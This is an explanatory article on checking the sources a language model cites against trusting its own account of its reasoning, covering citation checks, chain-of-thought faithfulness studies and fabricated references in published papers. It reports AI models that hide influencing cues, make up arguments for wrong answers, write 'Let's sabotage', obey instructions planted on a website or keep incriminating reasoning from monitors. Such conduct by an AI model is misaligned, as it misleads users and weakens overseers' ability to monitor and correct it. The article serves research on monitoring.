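# Checking the evidence a language model cites versus trusting its account of its own reasoning

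## What is the difference between checking a model's evidence and trusting its explanation?

A language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models, about medicine, law, science and many other subjects. A wrong answer reads as well as a right one, so readers need another reason to believe it. A model can offer one by explaining how it reached the answer or by citing sources that the reader can look up.

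Many models write out intermediate steps while working towards an answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ordinary models, which write these steps when a user prompts them to, from "reasoning models", which developers train to write them at length before giving a final answer. A model can also explain its answer after giving it. Both kinds of explanation are self-reports, meaning the model's own account of how it reached an answer, and the two can differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which compares downloadable reasoning models, describes many cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges a misleading hint but the visible answer never mentions it.

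Citations mostly depend on retrieval, in which a search system finds documents related to the question and adds them to the model's input. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence. Of the systems that used outside documents, 58% retrieved them before writing the answer, while 18% wrote the answer first and then searched for documents to attach. The usual format was the inline citation, a marker directly after the claim it supports. Some systems also quote the source verbatim, so that readers don't have to search a whole document for the relevant line.

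GopherCite, which DeepMind built in 2022, was an early system of that kind. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) divides the checking of GopherCite's answers between a program, which confirms that the quotation is verbatim, and people, who judge whether it supports the answer. The program performs a deterministic check, which follows fixed rules, gives the same result on the same input and involves no model's judgement. This division is a good start, but a reader deciding whether to rely on a cited answer needs to check more than these two things.

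### Six questions about one citation

| Question | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A fixed rule |
| Are the quoted words in it? | A fixed rule |
| Do they support the claim? | Judgement, by a person or a model |
| Do they represent the whole evidence? | Judgement, after a search for what the answer left out |
| Is the claim true? | Judgement about the source and about the world |
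| Did the source shape the answer? | An experiment on the model; self-report purports to answer it directly |

In an invented example, a trial report contains the sentence "drug A lowered blood pressure in patients under 60, but not in older patients". A model retrieves the report and answers that drug A lowers blood pressure. It cites the report and quotes only the words "drug A lowered blood pressure".

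A program can look up the report's identifier in a registry and compare the title, authors and date with those in the citation. It can then search the report for the quotation, once someone has decided how to treat things such as line breaks and stray punctuation. The citation for Drug A passes both checks, because the report is real and contains the five words in that order.

A source supports a claim if the cited text is enough to establish it. Full support covers every part of the claim, while partial support covers only some. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) tests for support by putting "According to the source" in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree. Suppose the claim is that drug A lowers blood pressure, and the quotation from the trial report is exact but leaves out a qualification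 in the same sentence. The claim is then too broad, so the report gives it partial support at most.

That verdict depends on how much of the report the judge gets to read. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested fourteen models on questions about clinical guidelines, using fixed rules to check the quotations and a language model to judge whether they supported the claims. They call the fault in the drug A answer "scope inflation", as when a claim about diabetic patients becomes a claim about all patients. It looks rare in their results. Of 401 claims by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that the quotations did not fully support, they classed only nine as scope inflation. But their judge saw only the question, the claim and the quotations. With only those, a judge could not know about the older patients in the drug A trial and would probably pass the claim. The count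 may therefore miss cases where the model's quotation leaves out the same qualification as its claim.

Whether a source supports an answer also depends on the conversation. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers "he was 25 years old", which can't be checked against a source until we know who "he" is and when he was 25. They therefore have raters judge the full meaning of a sentence in its context. If the user had asked about a patient aged 45, "Drug A lowers blood pressure" would amount to a claim about someone under 60, and the report would support it. If the patient were 70, the report would contradict it. A string search would give the same result in both conversations, because the answer and the quotation are the same.

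Now suppose the model restores the age limit and writes that drug A lowers blood pressure in patients under 60. The report fully supports this claim, but there may be four other trials in which the drug didn't lower anyone's blood pressure. Citing genuine evidence for a claim while leaving out the evidence against it is cherry-picking. Menick and colleagues say their method cannot rule this out, because a study can look convincing to a reader who does not know that several others failed to replicate it. Reading the cited report more closely won't reveal the four missing trials. Someone has to search for them and decide how much each one should count.

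### Support without truth, and truth without support

Even a fully supported claim that fairly represents the published trials can be false, because the monitors may have been faulty or the effect may have been due to chance. Philosophers call such evidence misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evidence* defines misleading evidence, roughly, as evidence for something false, and still counts it as genuine evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of physicists in the late 1700s, who had good reasons to believe Newtonian physics, which Einstein later showed to be wrong.

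Menick and colleagues measured the gap between how often answers are supported by a quotation and how often they are true. They ran GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, and had people rate the same answers in two ways. When raters saw the quotations, they found 59.3% of the answers both plausible and supported. When they instead saw the answers next to the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they found only 22.2% truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The gap is presumably much smaller on everyday questions. Part of it also comes from how the raters applied the word "supported". Their instructions told them to mark an answer unsupported if they knew it was false, so "wings" should have failed. The raters' comments suggest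 they could see that such claims were untrue, but Menick and colleagues think an intuitive reading of "supported" could justify passing them.

A claim can also be true without support from its citation. If a larger trial later finds that drug A works at every age, the model's original claim was true even though its citation didn't establish it. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that a medical claim that goes beyond its quotation may still be clinically correct. Some true claims have no source to quote. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which follows from the presidents' occupations but probably isn't stated on any page. They suspect that in such cases, a system that must always provide a quotation tends to favor the false answer. For example, web pages repeat the slogan that Red Bull gives you wings, but hardly any deny it.

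If a source supports a claim, the claim is right as long as the source is right about it. Researchers in this field have mostly been careful to promise no more than that. *RARR* (2022), which describes a system that finds evidence for a model's text and edits the text to match, avoids the term "fact-checking" because "attribution does not entail correctness". In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) argue that it is extremely hard to judge whether any but the simplest claim is factual, so users should be able to inspect the sources and decide for themselves. For example, if a model cites a trial report for the sentence "drug A lowers blood pressure", users can see who wrote the report and read its methods section, which they can't do when the model gives no citation.

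### Whether the source shaped the answer

Everything so far concerns drug A and the literature on it. A reader may also want to know where the model's answer came from. The model may have learned about drug A from its training data, answered from memory, and then picked the trial report because it agreed with that answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from the document or already knew it.

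A cited source or stated reason is faithful if it shaped the answer. The word causes confusion because some researchers use it for answers that agree with their sources. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Keeping "faithful" for the causal part alone is clearer, since support and causal effect can each occur without the other. If the model had read the trial report, missed the second half of the sentence and written its over-broad claim as a result, the citation would be faithful but would only partially support the claim. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which the model recalls the answer from training and attaches a document that happens to confirm it. When a system writes the answer before searching for documents, its citations cannot be faithful.

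Comparing the claim with the report cannot show which of these happened. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) explains that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written, so the support check passes. The paper proposes changing the source and asking again. For drug A, this would mean replacing "lowered" with "raised" throughout the report. If the model now answers that the drug raises blood pressure, it was using the report; if the answer stays the same, it came from memory. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) removes the information instead. It counts the information as influential if the model gives the matching answer when the information is present, and does so in at most one of four attempts when it is absent. *ProvenAI* (2026) separately scores whether the answer is correct, whether the citations match the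 expected sources, and whether removing a source changes the output.

These experiments require running the model again on altered input, which someone reading a finished answer will rarely do. Self-report appears to make this unnecessary, because the model can write that it relied on the trial report. Wallat and colleagues class inline citations as a kind of self-explanation too, at least when the model writes them along with the answer. On that view, a citation after "drug A lowers blood pressure" points to a document, which anyone can open, and also implies that the model got the answer from that document, which the reader has to take on trust.

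### The case for each

Philosophers disagree about when a hearer may believe a speaker's word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that the hearer may believe what people say unless there is reason for doubt. Checking a model's evidence is useful because it lets the reader avoid this dispute. Someone who opens the trial report and finds the age limit has learned about it without having to judge the model's honesty or competence. They would have learned it just as well if the model had chosen the citation to mislead them.

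An ordinary reader has no comparable way to check a model's account of its own computation. The encyclopedia gives the example of a friend who announces that he has a new puppy. Over the years you can visit, see the puppies, and build up a record of how reliable he is on the subject. Where researchers have built such a record for models by experiment, the results are discouraging. Zhou and colleagues found that most of eleven leading models rarely disclosed that a user's suggestion had changed their answer.

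A reader who checks the evidence no longer has to trust the model, but still has to trust the people who ran the trial. A citation also gives no protection if nobody opens it, and checking takes time. According to the encyclopedia, most people lack the time and resources to confirm more than a little of what others tell them.

The case for reading a model's explanation is that it can include the model's reasons, which no source can contain. If the model left out the older patients, its chain of thought might include the assumption that the user was young, a plan to keep the answer short, or the observation that the user works for the manufacturer. A reader would respond differently to each of these, but the trial report is the same in all of them. Korbak and colleagues give examples from real tests of AI agents, in which models wrote "Let's sabotage" or recorded that they were transferring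 money because a website had told them to. Those cases involved an action and a stated reason for it, with no citation to check.

Influence matters for factual answers too. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model's agreement with a user's suggested answer is independent corroboration if the model would have given that answer anyway, but adds no evidence if the model agrees only because of the suggestion. If a doctor writes "I think drug A works, doesn't it?" and the model says yes and cites a genuine trial report, she can learn from the report what the trial found, but not whether the model's yes counts as a second opinion.

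Korbak and colleagues also argue that on hard problems, the chain of thought is part of the model's reasoning as well as a description of it. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models when they wrote, a sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text, because the network has no other way to carry intermediate results forward. They add that the chain of thought is an incomplete record even on these problems. The argument applies least to an answer like the one about drug A, which a model can produce with hardly any reasoning.

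The case for trusting a model's account of its reasoning has also weakened since 2025. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) write that a readable chain of thought helps only if it matches the computation the model performed. They collect statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that the companies' newest models are harder to monitor by reading their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor had and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

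## How accurate are models' accounts of their own reasoning?

Nobody has a complete record of why a large neural network gave a particular answer, so there is nothing to compare the model's explanation with. Researchers get around this by planting a reason themselves and then looking for it in the explanation. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note the answer.
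2. Ask it again with a cue added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the one the cue points to.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the cue.

Researchers usually call the resulting percentage a faithfulness rate. "Disclosure rate" would be more exact, because the experiment tests only whether the model mentions one influence that the experimenter already knows about. A model that mentions the professor would pass even if everything else it said about its reasoning were wrong.

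### What models leave out

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased the prompt, for instance by including worked examples in which the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention the pattern. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that this rules out the simplest picture of a chain of thought, in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning produces the answer. If the pattern changes the answer while the reasoning stays roughly the same, the pattern must be affecting the answer by some route other than the reasoning.

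In 2025, Anthropic ran the experiment on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Averaged over several kinds of cue, Claude's chain of thought mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where the model had used it, and R1's did in 39%. The rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1 on cues that a developer would especially want to know about, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer.

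Explanations that left out the cue were, on average, substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. Anthropic then trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer that a cue pointed to. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time. Often they made up an argument for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, the question is what increases cancer risk, and a cue points to the wrong answer, fish. The model writes a long case for fish without mentioning the cue. A reader who trusted that explanation would be misled about both the medicine and how the model reached its answer.

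Both of those models are now old, and two is a small sample. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested twelve reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue in 41,832 runs. A text cue changed the answer in 10,276 cases. For each of these, Young used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the cue. The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

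The disclosure rate varied widely with the kind of cue. It was 35.5% when the cue was a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, 53.9% when it was the professor's opinion, and 79.4% when it was an answer obtained through unauthorized access. The models were therefore least likely to disclose the influences that are common in everyday chatbot use, namely a person's opinion and the chatbot's own earlier statements.

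Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, and its acknowledgment rate in *Lie to Me* was 74.8%, nearly twice what Anthropic had found. Young suggests that the newer cues were more explicit, that the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. The direction of the cues may also matter, since all of Young's pointed to wrong answers while some of Anthropic's pointed to correct ones. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, the rates in *Lie to Me* overstate how often models acknowledge cues that lead them to the right answer.

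Someone reading a single explanation needs to know how likely it is that a cue changed the answer when the explanation doesn't admit to it, which the disclosure rate doesn't directly measure. Young's counts allow a rough estimate. In 3,115 of the 29,880 runs with the five kinds of text cue, the cue changed the answer and Claude Sonnet 4 found no acknowledgment. In about 19,600 others, the answer didn't switch to match the cue. So among explanations that don't admit to relying on a cue, the cue changed the answer in about one in seven. Some of these may be false alarms, since Young ran each version of a question only once, and a model that alternates between two options can switch without any influence from the cue. On the other hand, this estimate is for a reader who knows that there was a cue and what it was, and ordinary readers don't know which influences to look for.

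The four-step design also discards most of the data. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of instances, and many of them didn't mention the cue in those instances either. It seems wrong to count those omissions as unfaithful, because a cue that didn't change the answer isn't one of the reasons for it, although a reader might still want to know about it.

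### Mentioning a cue and relying on it

The last step of the experiment requires someone or something to decide whether an explanation "mentions" the cue, and the result depends heavily on how they do it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. One was a deterministic check, a list of 38 text patterns such as "the professor suggested". Another used the same list but sent every case without a match to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote. The remaining one was Claude Sonnet 4's verdict on whether the cue had served as a reason for the answer. The percentages that each method counted as faithful were as follows:

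| Model | Text patterns | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4 | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All twelve models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models when the patterns and the panel do the scoring, and seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 does. The two methods differ most on cases with the professor's opinion, where the patterns and panel passed 97.3% and Sonnet passed 53.9%. The patterns and panel passed 883 cases that Sonnet failed, and the reverse happened only twice.

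Suppose a chain of thought reads "the professor says B, but let me work it out", and then works its way to B. The pattern matches because the text mentions the professor. But the model had chosen a different answer before it was told the professor's, so presenting B as the result of independent work is misleading about why the model chose it. Sonnet's stricter standard is therefore more useful to a reader deciding whether to believe an explanation. Still, 69.7% may not be the true figure. Young didn't have people label any cases by hand, so nobody knows how often Sonnet's verdicts were right.

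These rates are for the chain of thought, which many users never open. In *Lie to Me*, Young also searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for keywords related to the cue. On average, the keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* classifies each case in a nearly identical set. The keywords appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the final answer in 0.5%.

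The figure of 87.5% is probably too high, because the keywords included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which are likely to turn up by accident in a chain of thought thousands of words long. The model also had to select exactly one answer and wasn't asked for its reasons, so a final answer may leave out the professor simply because it is short. Still, a user who reads only the final answer usually won't find out about the cue, even when the model wrote about it in its chain of thought.

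When a model answers with citations, much of what influences its answer may come from a search tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source of the influence matters. They gave 15 downloadable models questions on which people's values differ, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with material showing the user's preference. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They counted the influence as disclosed only if the chain of thought contained a stated intention to tailor the answer to the user.

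All 15 models disclosed this less often when the material came through the tool, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. The cues concerned the user's views, so the result may not apply to other material, such as the findings of a retrieved trial report. But Gema and colleagues drew the cues from emails, notes and browsing history, which people now let AI agents read.

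### Contradictions without a cue

Anthropic concedes that its scenarios were somewhat contrived, because questions don't normally come with a planted answer. Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without planted answers in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. The facts about X and Y can't justify both answers, so something the arguments don't mention, perhaps a bias towards "yes" or "no", must have influenced them.

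Someone who asked only one of the questions would have seen a sensible argument for a definite answer. If that answer happened to be right, even an expert might have found nothing wrong with the argument.

Tests of this kind may not show how often this happens in today's best models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that such tests depend on errors that disappear as models improve. They expect planted cues to stop working too, because more capable models will no longer be misled by them. If a test stops finding unfaithful explanations, the explanations may have become faithful, or the models may only have stopped making the mistakes that revealed unfaithful ones.

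### Reasoning that the model has to write down

A model that reads "the answer is C" can write C with almost no reasoning, so its chain of thought can be unrelated to how it chose that answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) shows this in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, by measuring how much each written step changes the answer the model is heading toward. At least one step usually made a lasting difference when the prompt had no planted answer, but usually none did when it had one.

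Defenders of the chain of thought say that hard tasks matter more than this case. If Korbak and colleagues are right that a transformer has to write down long reasoning in order to do it at all, then the text will contain the reasoning when the task is hard enough. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in 2025 by giving models questions that they couldn't feasibly answer without a clue. When a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model was using it.

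Disclosure seems to depend on how much work the model has to do to be influenced by a cue, which can be very little even when the question is very hard. Anthropic found lower disclosure rates on harder questions, although the need to write things down should have raised them. But the cue in those experiments still gave the answer away, so using it was as easy on hard questions as on easy ones.

Emmons and colleagues tested cues that were difficult to work out in 2025, but only on Google's Gemini models. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) repeated their experiment on eleven models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The simple cue was a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. The complex cue was a rule that the model had to work out. For example, the rule might number the letters from A = 0 and give the correct answer as (X + D) mod 4.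 X is 23 and D is 3, and their sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the cue points to C. Dhoot used 60 questions per model and kept only those the model could usually answer correctly, so that following the cue meant giving up an answer it could usually get right.

Every model followed the simple cue without saying so more often than it picked the same wrong option by chance. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. So planted cues still work on recent models, contrary to what Mayne and colleagues expected. With the complex cue, the largest excess was 5 points. Models mostly ignored that cue, and when they followed it, they wrote out the calculation.

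This supports METR's finding, but Dhoot notes that it can't show why the models behaved as they did. They may have been unable to work out the rule, or less inclined to follow a cue that took effort. A further experiment compared how well each model could solve such rules with and without writing anything down, and the results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do multi-digit multiplications in their heads that most of the others could do only by writing out their work. Even when models could have used the cue silently, they mentioned it in more than 70% of cases. This is reassuring for now, but it also means that their openness was partly a habit, probably acquired in training. Dhoot warns that it could disappear if developers trained models against the systems that monitor them.

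This argument doesn't help much with a short factual answer like the one about drug A, which takes hardly any reasoning. On a hard problem, it covers only the reasoning that the model can't do silently. A model could write out a long and necessary calculation about dosages and still choose between two readings of the result because the user had hinted at one of them. The written reasoning might not show the hint's effect, because the model can follow a hint without writing anything down.

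METR and the other defenders mostly have a different use in mind, where a developer or monitoring program reads the reasoning behind many actions to catch some of the bad ones. For that purpose, the text only has to be better than nothing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring the chain of thought as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. That can be true even if many explanations omit something important. A monitor that catches half of all sabotage attempts is valuable, but someone reading a single explanation doesn't know whether it leaves out something important. It is uncertain how long even monitors can rely on the text, since OpenAI expects, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they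 grow more intelligent.

### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

Mayne and colleagues propose a different way to test a model's explanation. If the explanation gives the model's real criteria, reading it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. This property is called simulatability.

Mayne and colleagues' test starts with a short profile, such as a description of a man in his forties with a certain type of chest pain, normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure. The model under test predicts whether he has heart disease and explains its answer. The researchers then take another profile from the same medical dataset that differs in at most two features. A second model sees the first profile and the answer, and guesses how the model under test will answer for the new patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once after reading it. The model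 under test then answers for the new patient, and the researchers check the guesses against that answer.

The measure, called normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is 30%. A score of 100% means the explanation makes the model perfectly predictable in nearby cases. Zero means the explanation doesn't help, and a negative score means it makes predictions less accurate.

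Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets about health, business and ethics. They averaged the results over five predictor models. Explanations helped the predictors for all 18 models, with scores between 11% and 37%. The predictors' raw accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user.

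This is the best evidence that self-reports carry real information, and unlike the hint experiments, it doesn't depend on tricking the model. But an explanation might help a predictor just by listing sensible considerations that any model could list. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer but had no access to the first model's workings. Predictors did slightly worse with the replacements. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements, and the difference was smaller in the other four families.

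Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference is consistent enough to be convincing, but it is small. A model that could only guess at the reasons provided around nine tenths of the benefit, so the predictors mostly learned how a reasonable judge might reach that answer. This is useful when the model is a reasonable judge, but it is a poor way to find cases where the model isn't one.

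The scores also fall well short of what's possible. Models' answers are somewhat random, so even a perfect explanation wouldn't make them fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this randomness caps Qwen3-32B's score at about 78%, but its explanations reached only about 36%. Average scores varied by subject, from 43% for predicting diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas. Every question had just two possible answers, and the models had no obvious reason to misreport how they decided.

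Explanations can help on average and still do harm in individual cases. In 5–15% of cases, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation, and Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The rate was around 15% for the smallest models and 6–9% for the leading ones. For example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men, although the same principle would again have meant carrying on. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. GPT-5.2's explanation was coherent and stated a principle that many people hold, but it didn't indicate that the victims' sex made any difference, which the researchers found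 only by swapping the groups and asking again.

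## What can a program verify without judging meaning?

A program can check whether a cited paper exists by searching a database, and whether a quotation is genuine by searching the paper. Neither check requires access to the model, whereas showing that the victims' sex had affected GPT-5.2's answer required a new experiment. But references and quotations often differ slightly from the originals for innocent reasons, so the program needs a rule for near misses, and any such rule will miss some real errors.

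### Looking up a reference

The program first splits the reference into title, authors, journal, year and, if there is one, DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers register for most journal articles). It then looks up the work's record by DOI in Crossref, a large DOI registry, or searches by title there or in a free index of papers such as Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex.

Finally, the program compares what it found with the reference. If the details agree, the work counts as found. If the program found a real work but the details conflict, perhaps because the DOI belongs to another paper, the reference is mismatched. If it found nothing similar enough, the reference is unresolved.

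Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, reduced the comparison to a single score:

$$s = 0.60\,t + 0.20\,a + 0.15\,y + 0.05\,v$$

Here *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* the overlap in authors' last names, *y* the agreement of the years and *v* the similarity of the journal or conference names, all on a scale from 0 to 1. If the years differ by one, *y* is 0.5. Their program labels a citation "existing" if the best candidate scores at least 0.85, "unresolved" if it scores between 0.60 and 0.85, and "fabricated" if it scores lower or there is no candidate.

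These weights can give odd results. A citation with the right title, year and journal but entirely wrong authors scores 0.80, so it is unresolved. One with the right authors, year and journal but a title only 75% similar to the real one scores 0.85 and passes.

Raising the similarity threshold makes a program accept fewer invented citations but reject more real ones. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) reports a hand check of how a program classified 115 citations by title similarity alone. At a threshold of 80%, the program accepted 24 invented citations and rejected one real one. At 90%, it accepted 8 invented citations and rejected three real ones. At 95%, it accepted fewer still but rejected more real papers over details such as a different subtitle, so its overall accuracy was no better than at 90%.

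A working link or DOI doesn't show that a citation is real either. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *CITECHECK* that a fabricated citation may combine a real paper's address with an unrelated title and authors. A program that only checked whether the address opened would accept it. Their system searches several indexes in turn, then uses a language model to score how well the reference matches the closest record. It correctly classified 88.9% of its test citations as exact, slightly wrong or fabricated. Because a model does the comparison, however, the check is no longer deterministic.

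### What an unresolved reference means

Zhao, Tang and Qian ran their check on 17,443 citations that four models had written without search tools. The models were Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and two small downloadable ones, and each answered 144 questions under five sets of instructions. The highest share of citations labeled as existing was 47.5%, for Claude Sonnet when the prompt asked for a survey of the literature.

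With ordinary instructions, the program could confirm 38.1% of the papers Claude Sonnet cited and 23.5% of those GPT-4o cited. When the prompt allowed only papers from a recent span of years, these rates fell to 11.9% and 1.9%, although nearly all the citations had dates in the right range. These models are now old, and chatbots can usually search the web, so the rates are a poor guide to what a user would get today.

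The other 52.5% of Claude Sonnet's citations, which the program labeled fabricated (16.1%) or unresolved (36.4%), were not necessarily invented. Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 100 citations from the whole study by hand. Of the 35 unresolved ones, 16 were invented, 4 were real, and 15 remained uncertain. Of the 33 labeled fabricated, 2 were real.

In published science, failing to find a reference is much weaker evidence that it was invented. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Their first search failed for 4.9%, most often because the reference wasn't to an academic work or the program had extracted the title badly. They used a language model to set aside the non-academic sources and repair the titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They then searched for those in Google Scholar.

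Some references were still unmatched after that, and their share had been fairly stable before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Zhao, Wang and colleagues therefore treat the earlier rate as the normal level of error and attribute only the later increase to hallucination, without classifying individual references as invented. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

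The meaning of "unresolved" depends on where the reference came from. If a model wrote it from memory, the chance that it is invented may be around half. If a careful researcher compiled the reference list, the program has probably failed to find a real work.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five citation-checking tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 had problems, such as a wrong DOI or a title that matched nothing. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 of the bad ones. HalRef flagged the most sound references, 53 of the 71. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors partly to faulty extraction from PDFs, incomplete records and gaps in the databases.

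The test was small, with only three documents, and a third of the references had problems, which is far more than usual. If RefChecker had the same error rates on 1,000 references of which ten were bad, it would flag nearly all of the ten along with about 500 good ones, and someone would have to look at every flagged reference.

### Fabricated references in published papers

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published in *The Lancet* an audit of references in biomedical papers. According to HealthDay (2026), it covered 2,471,758 open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026, with about 125.6 million references. The researchers checked the 97.1 million references with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical literature, and left out the other 23%.

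CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how an audit checked references. A program retrieved the record for each identifier and compared it with the details in the citing paper. It removed false alarms from the mismatches, then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the remaining works. The audit counted a reference as an error if the work existed under a different identifier, and as fabricated if no database contained it.

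The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one reference in 24,000 and one paper in 880. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In one paper on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references that the program checked were fabricated. They fitted the paper's narrow subject, named real urologists as authors and had plausible dates, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect them without looking them up.

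About 91% of the references that the audit's system flagged as fabricated really were. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the audit didn't estimate how many fabricated references it missed. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the audit also used AI to tell fabrications from harmless differences such as shortened titles, so the count doesn't come from fixed rules alone.

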